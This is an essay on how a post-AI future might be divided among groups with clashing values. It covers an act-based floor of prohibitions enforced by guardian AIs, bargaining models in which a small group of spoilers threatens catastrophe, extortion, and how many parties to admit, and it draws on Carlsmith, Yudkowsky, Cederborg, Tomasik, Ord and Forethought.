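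In the next stage of the thought experiment, the paperclip lovers work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and grow rich through honest trade until they are the most powerful group on Earth. Most of the resources of the future will go to paperclips. Carlsmith stipulates that the paperclip lovers will go on respecting everyone's rights, and that people who want other things will have plenty of room for them. He still considers the result a "catastrophic waste of potential", but he thinks it is less like an invasion than like two countries racing to settle an empty territory. People may compete hard in such a race, but that does not give them the right to use violence as they could against a murderer.

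Carlsmith would not extend this tolerance to everyone. Nobody may torture a child, even in their own living room, and many people think that some abuses within a country justify outside intervention. Carlsmith applies the same principle to digital minds, which people may one day be able to abuse on a home computer. He therefore distinguishes peaceful paperclip makers from those who want to murder, to use their land for torture chambers, or to own "sentient, suffering slaves". His position is close to a floor that forbids certain acts even on private land.

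Carlsmith says that drawing the line takes work and probably requires specifically human values. He does not claim that the line is a "neutral arbiter" or that he knows exactly where it should go. A society that respected property and elections could still lose love, joy, beauty and even consciousness. He thinks people who care about these things need enough power to preserve them.

His argument has two weaknesses as a guide to dividing up the universe. First, he stipulates that the paperclip lovers will obey the law when they are strong, but real parties cannot know this about one another. Second, it is easiest to tolerate what people do with things they already own. He says himself that nobody owns the distant galaxies, so a reason not to interfere in someone's backyard does not show that they should receive a galaxy. The same difficulty arose with the Nicaragua judgment.

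He argues that having different values is not enough reason to exclude someone. If people already share the world with AI systems whose interests matter morally, he thinks those systems should plausibly have some influence too. The argument for excluding them because their values would make the future worse in our eyes also applies to many humans, and eventually to everyone but the person making it. The more kinds of difference a society accepts as grounds for coercion, the more it must choose between constant conflict and making everyone alike.

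### Dividing space by distance

People who want incompatible things might avoid conflict if they want them in different places. In a "stratified utopia", nearby space goes to people with familiar wishes, such as having friends, raising children and living in a recognisable world, while distant galaxies go to those with large and unusual aims, such as creating as much happiness as possible. Earth might be much as it is now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people might live for centuries or exist as computer programs, and the furthest regions might contain minds quite unlike ours.

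The gain from such trades comes from differences in what people care about. Suppose two groups prefer different regions, and each values its preferred region at 90 and the other at 10. If they split both regions equally, each gets 50, but if each takes the region it prefers, each gets 90. The trade in which ordinary people keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take everything else works the same way.

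One objection to dividing the future into territories is that some people's utopias are worse than nothing to other people. One person may see wild nature as an enormous amount of animal suffering that ought to end, while another thinks life in a world managed entirely by AI would be torture. Separating them does not help if each cares what happens in the other's territory. A possible reply is that few people hold such views, and that those who worry about wild animals tend to care about how many suffer, so they might accept a wild Earth in exchange for influence over much larger regions. This reply is weaker if nature lovers also want to fill distant galaxies with forests and predators.

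A rule forbidding certain acts would not settle the dispute over wild animals neutrally. If the rule counts wild animals as victims, the nature lovers lose, and if it doesn't, their opponents must accept what they regard as a universe full of atrocities.

Some versions of the idea also keep people in the inner regions from learning about the outer ones, to protect traditional ways of life. That would undermine the freedom to leave that Mill and Rawls relied on, because people cannot choose to move somewhere they have never heard of.

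### What an act-based settlement would need

An act-based settlement needs rules about at least seven things: parties, shares, forbidden acts, private territory, inspection, sanctions and amendment.

The parties are those who receive shares. Living humans are the easiest group to agree on, and Carlsmith's argument would add some AI systems. Minds that parties build later should not each bring a new share, because a party could then gain territory by copying itself. These minds could still have the floor's full protection.

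Equal shares are easy to justify, but people who are powerful today might prefer to fight for more. One compromise would give every party enough to prefer the settlement to a conflict, and divide the rest equally. Parties could then trade according to what they care about.

A settlement should define forbidden acts by what happens to the victim, not by the perpetrator's aim, because legal definitions that include an aim can miss a private torturer or an indifferent killer. The list might cover mass killing, slavery, torture, attacks on other parties' territory, stopping people from leaving, and interfering with whoever enforces the rules. Some of these are already in *AI 2040 Plan A* and Forethought's nightwatchman code.

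A similar method is already used to limit an AI system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, includes a few "hard constraints" that limit Claude's actions rather than its values. Anthropic describes these as bright lines for "especially high-stakes behaviors in which Claude should never engage", such as giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons.

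Anthropic does not rely on rules alone. It also wants Claude to have good values and judgement, because rules can fit badly in situations that nobody anticipated. A developer can try to shape an AI's values, whereas a settlement has to accept most of its parties as they are. The guardian AIs that enforce a settlement are an exception, because the parties would be building them and would be reckless to limit only what these AIs do. So even a settlement that ignores its parties' values would have to agree on the values of its guardians.

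The rules must apply inside every party's territory. Otherwise a party could commit forbidden acts unseen in its own star systems, as in Carlsmith's example of a living room with the blinds drawn. The guardians should also have authority to enforce only the listed prohibitions. If they could intervene against anything they disapproved of, they would be a government, and parties would no longer be free to live by their own doctrines.

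Inspection is the greatest threat to the parties' freedom. Finding one tortured mind might require examining every computer in a galaxy. In Yudkowsky's Last Judge proposal, a judge sees the outcome but reports only yes or no. A guardian could limit the intrusion in the same way, by searching everything and telling the other parties only whether it had found a breach. They would learn nothing about a party's religion or private life, but they would have to trust a verdict they could not check.

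When a guardian finds a breach, it should first stop the act and free the victims. Further penalties could include closer inspection and the loss of some territory. That territory should go to the victims, because giving it to the other parties would reward them for accusing one another. Penalties should also spare inhabitants who took no part, as the Nuremberg judges spared members who knew nothing of an organisation's crimes.

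An amendment process has to allow the parties to correct mistakes in the list of prohibitions without letting a majority use it to target a creed it dislikes. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a warning that some of the thinking behind that document may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". It suggests that Anthropic should always consult the philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest Claude model about changes, and say publicly when it overrules either. Anthropic can do this easily because it owns the document. The parties to a settlement would need stronger protection because they would have accepted their shares relying on its terms. They could require a very large majority drawn from opposed value systems, and rule out any amendment that penalises belief.

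### When the forbidden act is the goal

The ruler who wants only to torment people could join this settlement, but he could then do nothing he values. The most promising reply is to offer him a substitute without a victim, such as puppets that scream and beg but feel nothing. If he enjoys the spectacle, he loses little. In that case his doctrine never required real suffering, and the others were wrong to think it was a doctrine of torture.

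Puppets that feel no pain are useless to someone who wants his victims to suffer, once he knows what they are. He could have that knowledge erased from his memory, but if he cares about real suffering, he would probably feel he was cheating himself. Puppets also make inspection harder, because someone could easily hide a mind that does feel pain in a palace full of them. Offering puppets therefore works for people with cruel tastes but not for a doctrine centred on the act itself.

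The best remaining reply for such a doctrine is that nobody is entitled to victims. This justifies the ban, but it does not explain why the ruler should have a galaxy. The settlement could hold his share in trust until he or a successor proposed a permitted use for it. That would resemble value-based exclusion, but it would depend on what he asked to do with the territory, and he could end it by asking for a permitted use. Whether the other parties could safely offer him so little depends on what he could threaten to do.

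### Victims whom the rules do not count

Yudkowsky's example of the 80% shows a gap in any agreement among existing parties. Minds that don't exist yet cannot bargain, and people who plan to own them may gain from leaving them out. The parties could sincerely ban torture but define a victim as a human being, so the ban would not protect these minds.

One reply is that a few people who care strongly will protect the victims. Arbital's page argues that most people would gain little from hurting animals once they were rich, so a small minority that cared a great deal could prevent it. But the argument fails if most people want very much to be absolute rulers of their own artificial subjects. The page considers a case where 90% of humanity wants this, and concludes that a minority's strong objection would not be enough.

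A better reply is to define victims by what they can undergo, not by their species or origin. Carlsmith would go further and err on the side of including sophisticated agents that have preferences, because he doubts that current ideas of consciousness are clear enough to decide who deserves protection. He admits this leaves a hard question about where to stop, since people must be able to own a laptop but not a slave.

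Suppose a party wants to run a trillion copies of a program that has a 1% chance of being able to suffer. The expected number of victims is ten billion, but the actual number would be either zero or a trillion, since the copies are alike. The settlement could require the party to show that its program does not suffer before running it on that scale. No accepted test exists, so at first this rule would forbid many harmless programs. It is still the best available protection, and the parties could relax it as they learned more.

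Excluding cruel value systems would not close the gap. Someone with no interest in suffering might run the trillion programs to design better engines.

### Servants designed to be willing

A party could also build minds that love serving it. The ban on torture might protect them if they suffered, but if they were happy and said so, the party would argue that nobody was forcing them to serve.

Consent is a weak justification for work when the same party designed both the work and the wish to do it. A right to leave fails for the same reason. Extrapolating the worker's wishes does not help much either because, although Fred's considered wishes differed from his actual ones, a careful designer could build a mind that would still want to serve after learning everything and thinking for a thousand years.

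The settlement could ban making any mind that enjoys being useful, but everyone who creates a mind influences what it will want. Parents do this to some extent, and Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with. Such a ban would prohibit much of AI development, whether or not the systems involved have interests that matter.

A narrower rule would forbid anyone to exercise an owner's powers over such a mind. The 1926 definition of slavery already concerns those powers rather than the slave's feelings. The servants could go on serving, but their maker could not sell them, destroy them or rewrite their minds at will. If one of them stopped wanting to serve, it would have somewhere to go and a guardian to help it.

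This rule prevents the worst abuses but does not address the objection that creating a happily servile being is degrading in itself. Carlsmith's examples leave the point open because the slaves he mentions are suffering. If the servants are content and secure, the remaining complaint is hard to distinguish from a meddling preference, and an act-based settlement would probably have to allow such servants to be created.

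### Waste that breaks no rule

An act-based floor allows a party to fill its galaxies with paperclips, because doing so has no victims. Adding "waste" to the list of forbidden acts would be a mistake. A strict utilitarian could say that ordinary human life is wasteful too, because the same atoms could support far more happiness in some other form. Whoever defined waste would be choosing which value systems were worth having, so the rule would amount to value-based exclusion.

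Carlsmith answers that people who love joy and beauty should compete for resources and use them well. This may preserve some of what they value, but it helps little if they lose. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* offers a way to do better. A moral public good is something, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not it benefits them.

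The essay describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If they act alone, each fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which they value at 1,000. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person values all million galaxies at 1 apiece. The total of 1,000,000 is a thousand times better by each person's own standards.

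Each party, however, would do even better by leaving the others to contribute. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely but keeping a government that can tax, and it warns against millions of independent territories that nobody can compel to contribute. A settlement of self-governing star systems with a short list of prohibitions is very close to the arrangement it warns against. The parties would need to add a duty to contribute and agree on it before dividing up the galaxies.

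Even a modest tax could matter. If paperclip lovers owned 90% of all galaxies and everyone gave 10% of their resources to shared goods, the proportion of resources going to something other than paperclips would rise from 10% to 19%. But the paperclip lovers would be giving up resources for something they did not want, and would vote against the tax if they could.

The tax also depends on many people sharing a good aim. Forethought notes that a shared aim could be worthless or bad, such as "sadism or nothingness". Its model also assumes that people keep wanting more of a thing however much they have. If people always spent a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, coordination would not lead them to spend more.

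The tax reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, and the remaining loss is the best argument for excluding people because of their values. If those doing the excluding were right about what matters and used the extra galaxies accordingly, the future would contain much more of value. But both conditions would have to hold, and the excluded people would have done nothing wrong.

### Mistakes in the list

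Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get "at least three Wrong". He offered the figure out of humility, not as an estimate. But if each right independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, a list of ten would be free of mistakes only about 3% of the time, and a list of three about 34% of the time. This is a reason to keep the list short, though a shorter list is more likely to miss something terrible.

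Waiting until people are wiser to write the list of prohibitions would avoid locking in today's errors. Yudkowsky expected that a wiser humanity would probably include a bill of rights in whatever replaced his initial process. But his own example of the 80% shows the risk of waiting, since the first decision might be to permit the torture of created minds. If a settlement began with no prohibitions, protection against such acts would depend entirely on that first decision.

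Even if the list of forbidden acts is easy to amend, it may fail to protect new victims. If the original rules left out some kind of digital mind, and half the parties came to depend on owning such minds, those parties would block an amendment to protect the minds, much as slaveholding states once blocked abolition. Extending an existing ban to newly recognised victims should therefore need less agreement than adding a new ban. Guardians who enforced the rules from the start could also stop parties from expanding a doubtful practice while the others investigated it.

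Yudkowsky raised a more fundamental problem with dividing authority among individuals, which he called a one-way hatch. A collective process can give everyone permanent control of their own territory, but it is hard to return to a collective process afterward, because anyone can refuse. An amendment clause helps only if the parties accept at the outset that it can change their own shares, which makes those shares less secure. Dividing space in stages would limit the risk, but the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies out of reach while the parties waited.

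## Bargaining models with hostile value systems

The least the other parties can offer a ruler who wants only to torment people depends on what he would do if the talks failed. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal. A sensible party refuses any offer worth less to it than that, so someone who can make failure terrible for everyone else can demand a lot.

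### Gains from compromise

Parties who want very different things can still gain from a deal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes two groups racing to control the first AI powerful enough to decide the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

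They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60, and a guaranteed 60 is better than an expected 50. The deal works because the ecologists value some animals more than others and would give up many termites to keep the elephants.

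Each side's power affects the terms of the deal. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point would be 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik applies John Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. On the curve of possible deals that Tomasik assumes, both sides gain, but the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists only about 34.

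*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this otherwise, and each thinks the world is better for it. Even opponents can trade if they agree about something else. A supporter of gun control and a supporter of gun rights who each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns could both give the money to Oxfam instead.

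Ord acknowledges that only the parties to a trade are certain to gain. A trade can make things worse for people who took no part, and a settlement's worst victims may have no say in it. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with an algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners want a ban but settle for a rule that the company must show an ethics committee a clear need for the algorithm. Both sides prefer this to continued fighting, but some robots still suffer. Similarly, a settlement reached by bargaining alone could permit a little slavery as a concession to a party that wanted it badly, which a floor would rule out.

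### When there is nothing to trade

The gains disappear if two parties want to use the same resources for incompatible things and always want more. Suppose one party wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples. If the paperclip party has twice the power, it can take two thirds of the resources or fight with a two-thirds chance of winning everything. A risk-neutral party values these equally, so only the losses from fighting favour a deal. Tomasik notes that a small overlap between their goals would change this. If paperclips fitted inside staples, the staple party could offer to include some in return for a larger share.

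Similar doctrines can leave less room for trade than very different ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. No act of worship serves both gods, so the two people have little to offer each other, and each could make a better deal with an environmentalist.

Some parties would rather gamble than share. If a party thinks the value of a giant happy brain grows with the square of its size, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. It would prefer a 50% chance of everything, which is worth half as much as the whole. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare. People with sacred values are more common. They become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money, though they may give up one sacred thing for another.

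The hardest case is a spoiler, a party that intrinsically values what others regard as terrible. If its preferences are the exact reverse of everyone else's, no deal can benefit both sides. Yet under some bargaining rules, a small group of spoilers can take almost everything.

### How 1% could take the future

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a way to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives small groups some influence, whereas under majority rule 51% could ignore everyone else. Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes came to include a similar parliament, with delegates for people instead of theories.

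*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg 2023) identifies a serious flaw in that version. The flaw appears if a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The other delegates must act as if the fanatics' votes could win, so they have to treat that punishment as a real danger. They can remove the danger only by joining the fanatics in voting for a lesser punishment, which could still be monstrous. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for a quadrillion years. The heretics would accept this if the AI could think of something far worse.

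Yudkowsky agreed with the objection and put it into numbers in a 2023 note on Arbital. If the talks fail, one party chosen at random becomes dictator. Of the parties, 99% want heaven, which they value at 1, and 1% want a hell that the others consider 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An empty universe is worth 0. For the 99%, failure is therefore worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

Since this is less than 0, they would accept an offer of nothing, so the 1% can demand every galaxy in return for not creating hell.

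By the same sum, if the spoilers' share is *s*, failure is worth (1 − *s*) − 100*s*. This is zero, the value of an empty universe, when *s* = 1/101, or just under 1%. More generally, if hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the break-even share is 1/(1 + *h*), which is about 9% for *h* = 10 and about 0.1% for *h* = 1,000.

Spoilers below the break-even share still have a lot of leverage, because the others would accept any deal that leaves them even slightly better off than failure would. The table uses a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

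| Spoilers' share of the parties | Value of failure to the others if hell is possible | Value of failure to the others if hell is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| 1/101 (about 0.99%) | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2% | −1.02 | 0.98 |

At 0.5%, the others would give up about half the future to avoid failure. At 2%, they would accept something worse than an empty universe, as the heretics do in Cederborg's example.

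The same problem arises without the lottery. Suppose that if talks fail, each party keeps the territory it holds and does what it likes there. Spoilers with 1% of the territory would turn it into hell, and if value is proportional to territory, the others would again be left with −0.01.

Under this rule, the spoilers' leverage grows with how much the other parties dread what the spoilers want. A party could therefore gain by becoming crueller, especially if it could rewrite its own preferences. Ord worries about a milder version of this problem in moral trade, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

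### Why the floor has to come first

Now suppose that nobody can create hell, even as dictator. A spoiler who became dictator could still use everything for something worth 0 to the others. Failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to the others, and they would refuse any offer below that. The spoilers can therefore get at most 1% of the future, which is what any other group of their size could expect.

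The ban must hold even if the talks fail. If it is only a clause in the settlement, it applies only once everyone has signed, so failure is still worth −0.01. The spoilers could then demand nearly everything in return for signing the ban on hell, leaving the other parties with little more than their floor. So before the parties start dividing resources, they need to fix the floor and be able to enforce it, even against anyone who refuses to sign. Peremptory norms similarly bind states that never agreed to them.

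This is easy to arrange when programmers design one AI to bargain on everyone's behalf, since they choose what the AI does if the delegates fail to agree. In a settlement between independent parties, the disagreement point is whatever the parties could do to one another and to the people they already control, and a rule that nobody can enforce doesn't change it. If the cruel ruler has an army and a population of captives, he keeps his leverage unless the others can stop him.

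The parties may also have to negotiate what belongs in the floor, and that negotiation has its own disagreement point. A party that wanted slaves could ask for something in return for accepting a ban on slavery. The others can refuse only if they are strong enough to impose the ban without its consent. A group with 1% of the power probably could not stop them, but one with 30% might. In this model, it is therefore better to agree on a floor early, before any spoiler has territory that is hard to attack.

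Enforcement need not be perfect, but the worse the forbidden act, the more reliable it must be. If the guardian fails to stop a spoiler 1% of the time and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, failure to reach agreement is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.98 to the others, which is still good. If hell is 10,000 times as bad, the value falls back to −0.01.

Cederborg offers a different solution. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's wellbeing or the person approves of the AI taking it into account. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' preference for punishing heretics. The rule excludes preferences and not people, so the fanatics would keep their influence over everything else. But a preference for locking up a murderer is also about a person, and he may not approve of it. The AI could treat that preference as concern for his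 victims, but then the outcome depends heavily on how the AI describes each preference. The rule also protects only the people whose preferences the AI consults, while a floor defined by what victims can undergo would protect minds that don't exist yet.

### What the spoiler gains by joining

Once hell is impossible, a spoiler whose only goal is to create it gains nothing by signing the settlement. The others no longer need him to sign, though, because the floor binds him anyway.

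Most spoilers would probably want other things too. If a cruel ruler also likes comfort and flattery, the others could give him a luxurious planet in exchange for his galaxies. He would gain something he values, and they would get nearly all of his 1%. This moral trade becomes possible only when he can't use his galaxies for torture.

A spoiler might refuse out of spite and leave his galaxies empty, since an empty galaxy is worse for the others than a happy one. If the floor is effective, the others lose no more than his share. In the example, excluding the spoilers from the start would raise the value of the future for the others only from 0.99 to 1. The better reason to exclude them is that the guardian might fail, in which case the others could lose far more than 1%.

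### Threats

Unlike a spoiler, who would carry out the terrible act for its own sake, an extortionist does not want to do it and threatens it only to get something. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on risks of extreme suffering, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000.

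Pressing the button after Bob refuses would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so he might not believe her threat. But if he thinks the chance that she would press it is greater than 10%, he loses less on average by paying. If Alice knows that Bob never pays, though, she has no reason to threaten him. A firm policy of refusing can therefore deter extortionists. It doesn't deter spoilers, who would press the button anyway, so Cederborg made the fanatics sincere.

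Superintelligent AI could make threats more dangerous by making them believable. Forethought expects it to allow "iron-clad contracts", which would help parties who don't trust each other to trade. The same technology might let Alice bind herself to press the button if Bob refuses to pay. If Bob has also bound himself never to pay, she presses it and both lose.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of a future in which many groups bargain. The reasoning is like Yudkowsky's sum. If a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good, using 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats more than cancels the value of the other 99%. Bad things could outweigh good ones this much because they matter more morally, because there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, or because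 suffering takes fewer resources to produce. The paper adds that the people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Forethought is unsure whether all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether the system would last. It explains this doubt only briefly and says it has not studied threats closely. It says that there is little public writing on the subject, and that people are reluctant to share their research because learning about threats can make threats more likely. One possible reason for the doubt is that a party that is good at making threats would lose from a ban and could demand compensation for accepting it, which would itself be extortion.

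The floor could forbid threats as well as acts. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by unlawfully threatening another with force. But even without such a rule, many threats would be pointless, such as threatening to torture people when a guardian prevents torture everywhere.

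The floor doesn't prevent threats to do things that it allows but another party hates. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals because Bob cares about them and she doesn't. She can't do this if the floor protects animals, but otherwise Bob can't easily tell whether she is threatening him or offering a trade. Paul, who gave up meat in return for Victoria's donations, had eaten it because he found it convenient. If he had started eating meat only to be paid for stopping, that would have been extortion. His acts would look the same in both cases, and the difference is what he would have done if Victoria hadn't cared.

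Ord uses "counterfactual trust" to mean trust that the other side wouldn't have done the thing anyway. He thinks that contract law can't provide it, and that even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done. A rule against threats therefore depends on motives, which an act-based floor tries to avoid judging. The parties could limit the damage from mistaken judgments by copying the Vienna Convention and refusing to enforce payments obtained by threats, without punishing the threats. A party would then lose one deal because of a mistake, rather than its share. The rule would still need exceptions, because the guardian works partly by threatening penalties.

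### How many parties to admit

Spoilers would be a smaller worry if there were few parties, but then people with valuable and unusual views might also be missing. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models this balance, with four kinds of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas want to use as much of the universe as possible in the way that is actually best.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible.
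- Easygoers want a good life nearby and don't care much about distant galaxies.
- Destroyers would wipe out all value if they could, for example by triggering a physical process that destroys the universe.

Easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the bodhisattvas and rivals, who divide them. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of those galaxies, or zero if there is even one destroyer. Adding powerholders at first raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but once there is probably one, each additional powerholder mostly adds a risk of including a destroyer.

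Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. On that assumption, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that. The chance that at least one powerholder is a destroyer is then roughly as follows.

| Number of powerholders | Chance of at least one destroyer |
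|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 56% |
| 100 million | 98% |

These averages don't show how much the risk depends on the guessed rate of destroyers. Among 10,000 powerholders, the chance of at least one destroyer is 63% if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and 0.01% if it is 1 in 100 million.

The best number of powerholders can be worked out for any fixed set of rates. Let *d* be the rate of destroyers and *r* the combined rate of bodhisattvas and rivals. The expected value of the future with *N* powerholders is then proportional to (1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *d* − *r*)^*N*, the chance of having no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. For small rates, this is largest when *N* is about

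ln(1 + *r*/*d*) / *r*.

In one of Forethought's examples, 1 in 10,000 people are bodhisattvas and 1 in 10,000 are rivals. At those rates, the best number is about 5,500 at the highest destroyer rate and 50,000 at the lowest. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in a million, the best number ranges from about 10,000 to 2.7 million. Forethought puts the rate of bodhisattvas anywhere from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million.

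The figure of 10,000 is therefore not a recommended number of parties for a settlement. Forethought thinks the real optimum is probably higher than its models suggest, partly because concentrated power is unfair and often illegitimate. It also thinks a single actor is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much. Without destroyers, it finds that adding people like these helps until there are between 100,000 and a million of them. The model is more useful for showing that fear of destroyers is a reason to keep people out only if a destroyer could act on its wishes, which a floor is meant to prevent.

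The bargaining calculation also depends on unknown numbers. Nobody knows whether spoilers are 1% of humanity or one in a billion, or whether the worst possible hell is 100 times as bad as the best heaven is good. No experiment could settle this, and people with different moral views would give different ratios. The model also assumes that parties calculate expected values even for outcomes this extreme, which real people may not do. But if hell is worse than an empty universe and some party might create it, ruling it out before the talks always reduces that party's leverage.

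A settlement could also try to keep destroyers out by testing for them. Suppose 100 of a million parties are destroyers, and a test of values catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would exclude about 10,000 harmless parties and still let in 10 destroyers, and a single destroyer is enough to cause catastrophe. A guardian alone has a similar weakness. If it has a 1% chance of failing to stop each of the 100 destroyers, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

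Using both reduces the chance to about 10%, so exclusion adds protection when a single failure would ruin everything. But the parties could instead admit everyone and watch those flagged by the test more closely. If the guardian failed with them only 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one destroyer succeeded would be about 17%, and 10,000 harmless parties would keep their shares. All these rates are invented, and none of these risks is acceptable when the whole universe is at stake. Better guardians would also leave less risk for exclusion to remove.

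### Whether to believe a promise to refrain

In a footnote, Forethought suggests that the other powerholders could stop a destroyer by demanding "verifiable commitments" before letting it leave the solar system. The timing makes sense because departure is the last moment when they can all inspect each other. Tomasik also thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Afterwards, a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would need about 110 million years for each round of messages. Distant galaxies could destroy any inspectors it sent, and the congress might never be able to prove it.

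A party's promise may be worth little if its doctrine requires the act it promises not to commit. If the faith that must kill apostates promises not to, its members have conflicting duties, and the other parties need to know which one they will put first. Ord suggests that people with a rigid rule against breaking promises make good trading partners, whatever else they believe. By contrast, most people who judge acts only by their results should break a promise if nobody would find out and the results would be better. The faith's promise may be reliable if it teaches that God punishes oath-breakers more severely than those who spare apostates. But if it teaches that promises to unbelievers don't count, its promise is worthless, as Locke argued.

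Ord describes several ways to manage without such trust. The parties can monitor each other and stop cooperating if one cheats, but this works only if they keep dealing with each other, which a departing colony may not do. They can also place a deposit with a third party, in escrow, and lose it if they break the deal. For example, a colony could leave some of its territory near Earth in trust. But someone who thinks his soul is at stake will give up the deposit, and a destroyer expects the deposit to be destroyed along with everything else.

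The remaining option is to make the act impossible instead of relying on the promise. One way is to send with the colony an AI guardian that can stop the forbidden act and that the colonists can't remove. Tomasik suggests two other methods. Every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of value systems, or each galaxy could have enough members of each faction to keep the others in check. Both would lose much of the benefit of letting groups live apart, and one faction might eventually destroy the others.

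The other way to make the commitment verifiable is to change what the colony's members want. If they are digital minds, they could rewrite themselves so that they no longer feel bound to kill apostates, and let others inspect the result. This may be more reliable than any guardian, but requiring it would make a share conditional on giving up part of a doctrine, so anyone who refused would be excluded for their values. A settlement meant to limit only acts could accept such a change from parties who volunteer it, but should always offer the guardian as an alternative.

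A party that refused both would have to stay in the solar system because it had rejected a safeguard that applies to everyone, not because of its beliefs. For believers who think accepting a guardian is a sin, though, the result would be much the same as exclusion. The guardian would also have to keep its purpose for as long as the colony lasted. Tomasik doubts that complex AI systems that keep learning and changing can reliably preserve their goals for billions of years, and this doubt applies to the guardians as much as to the parties they watch.
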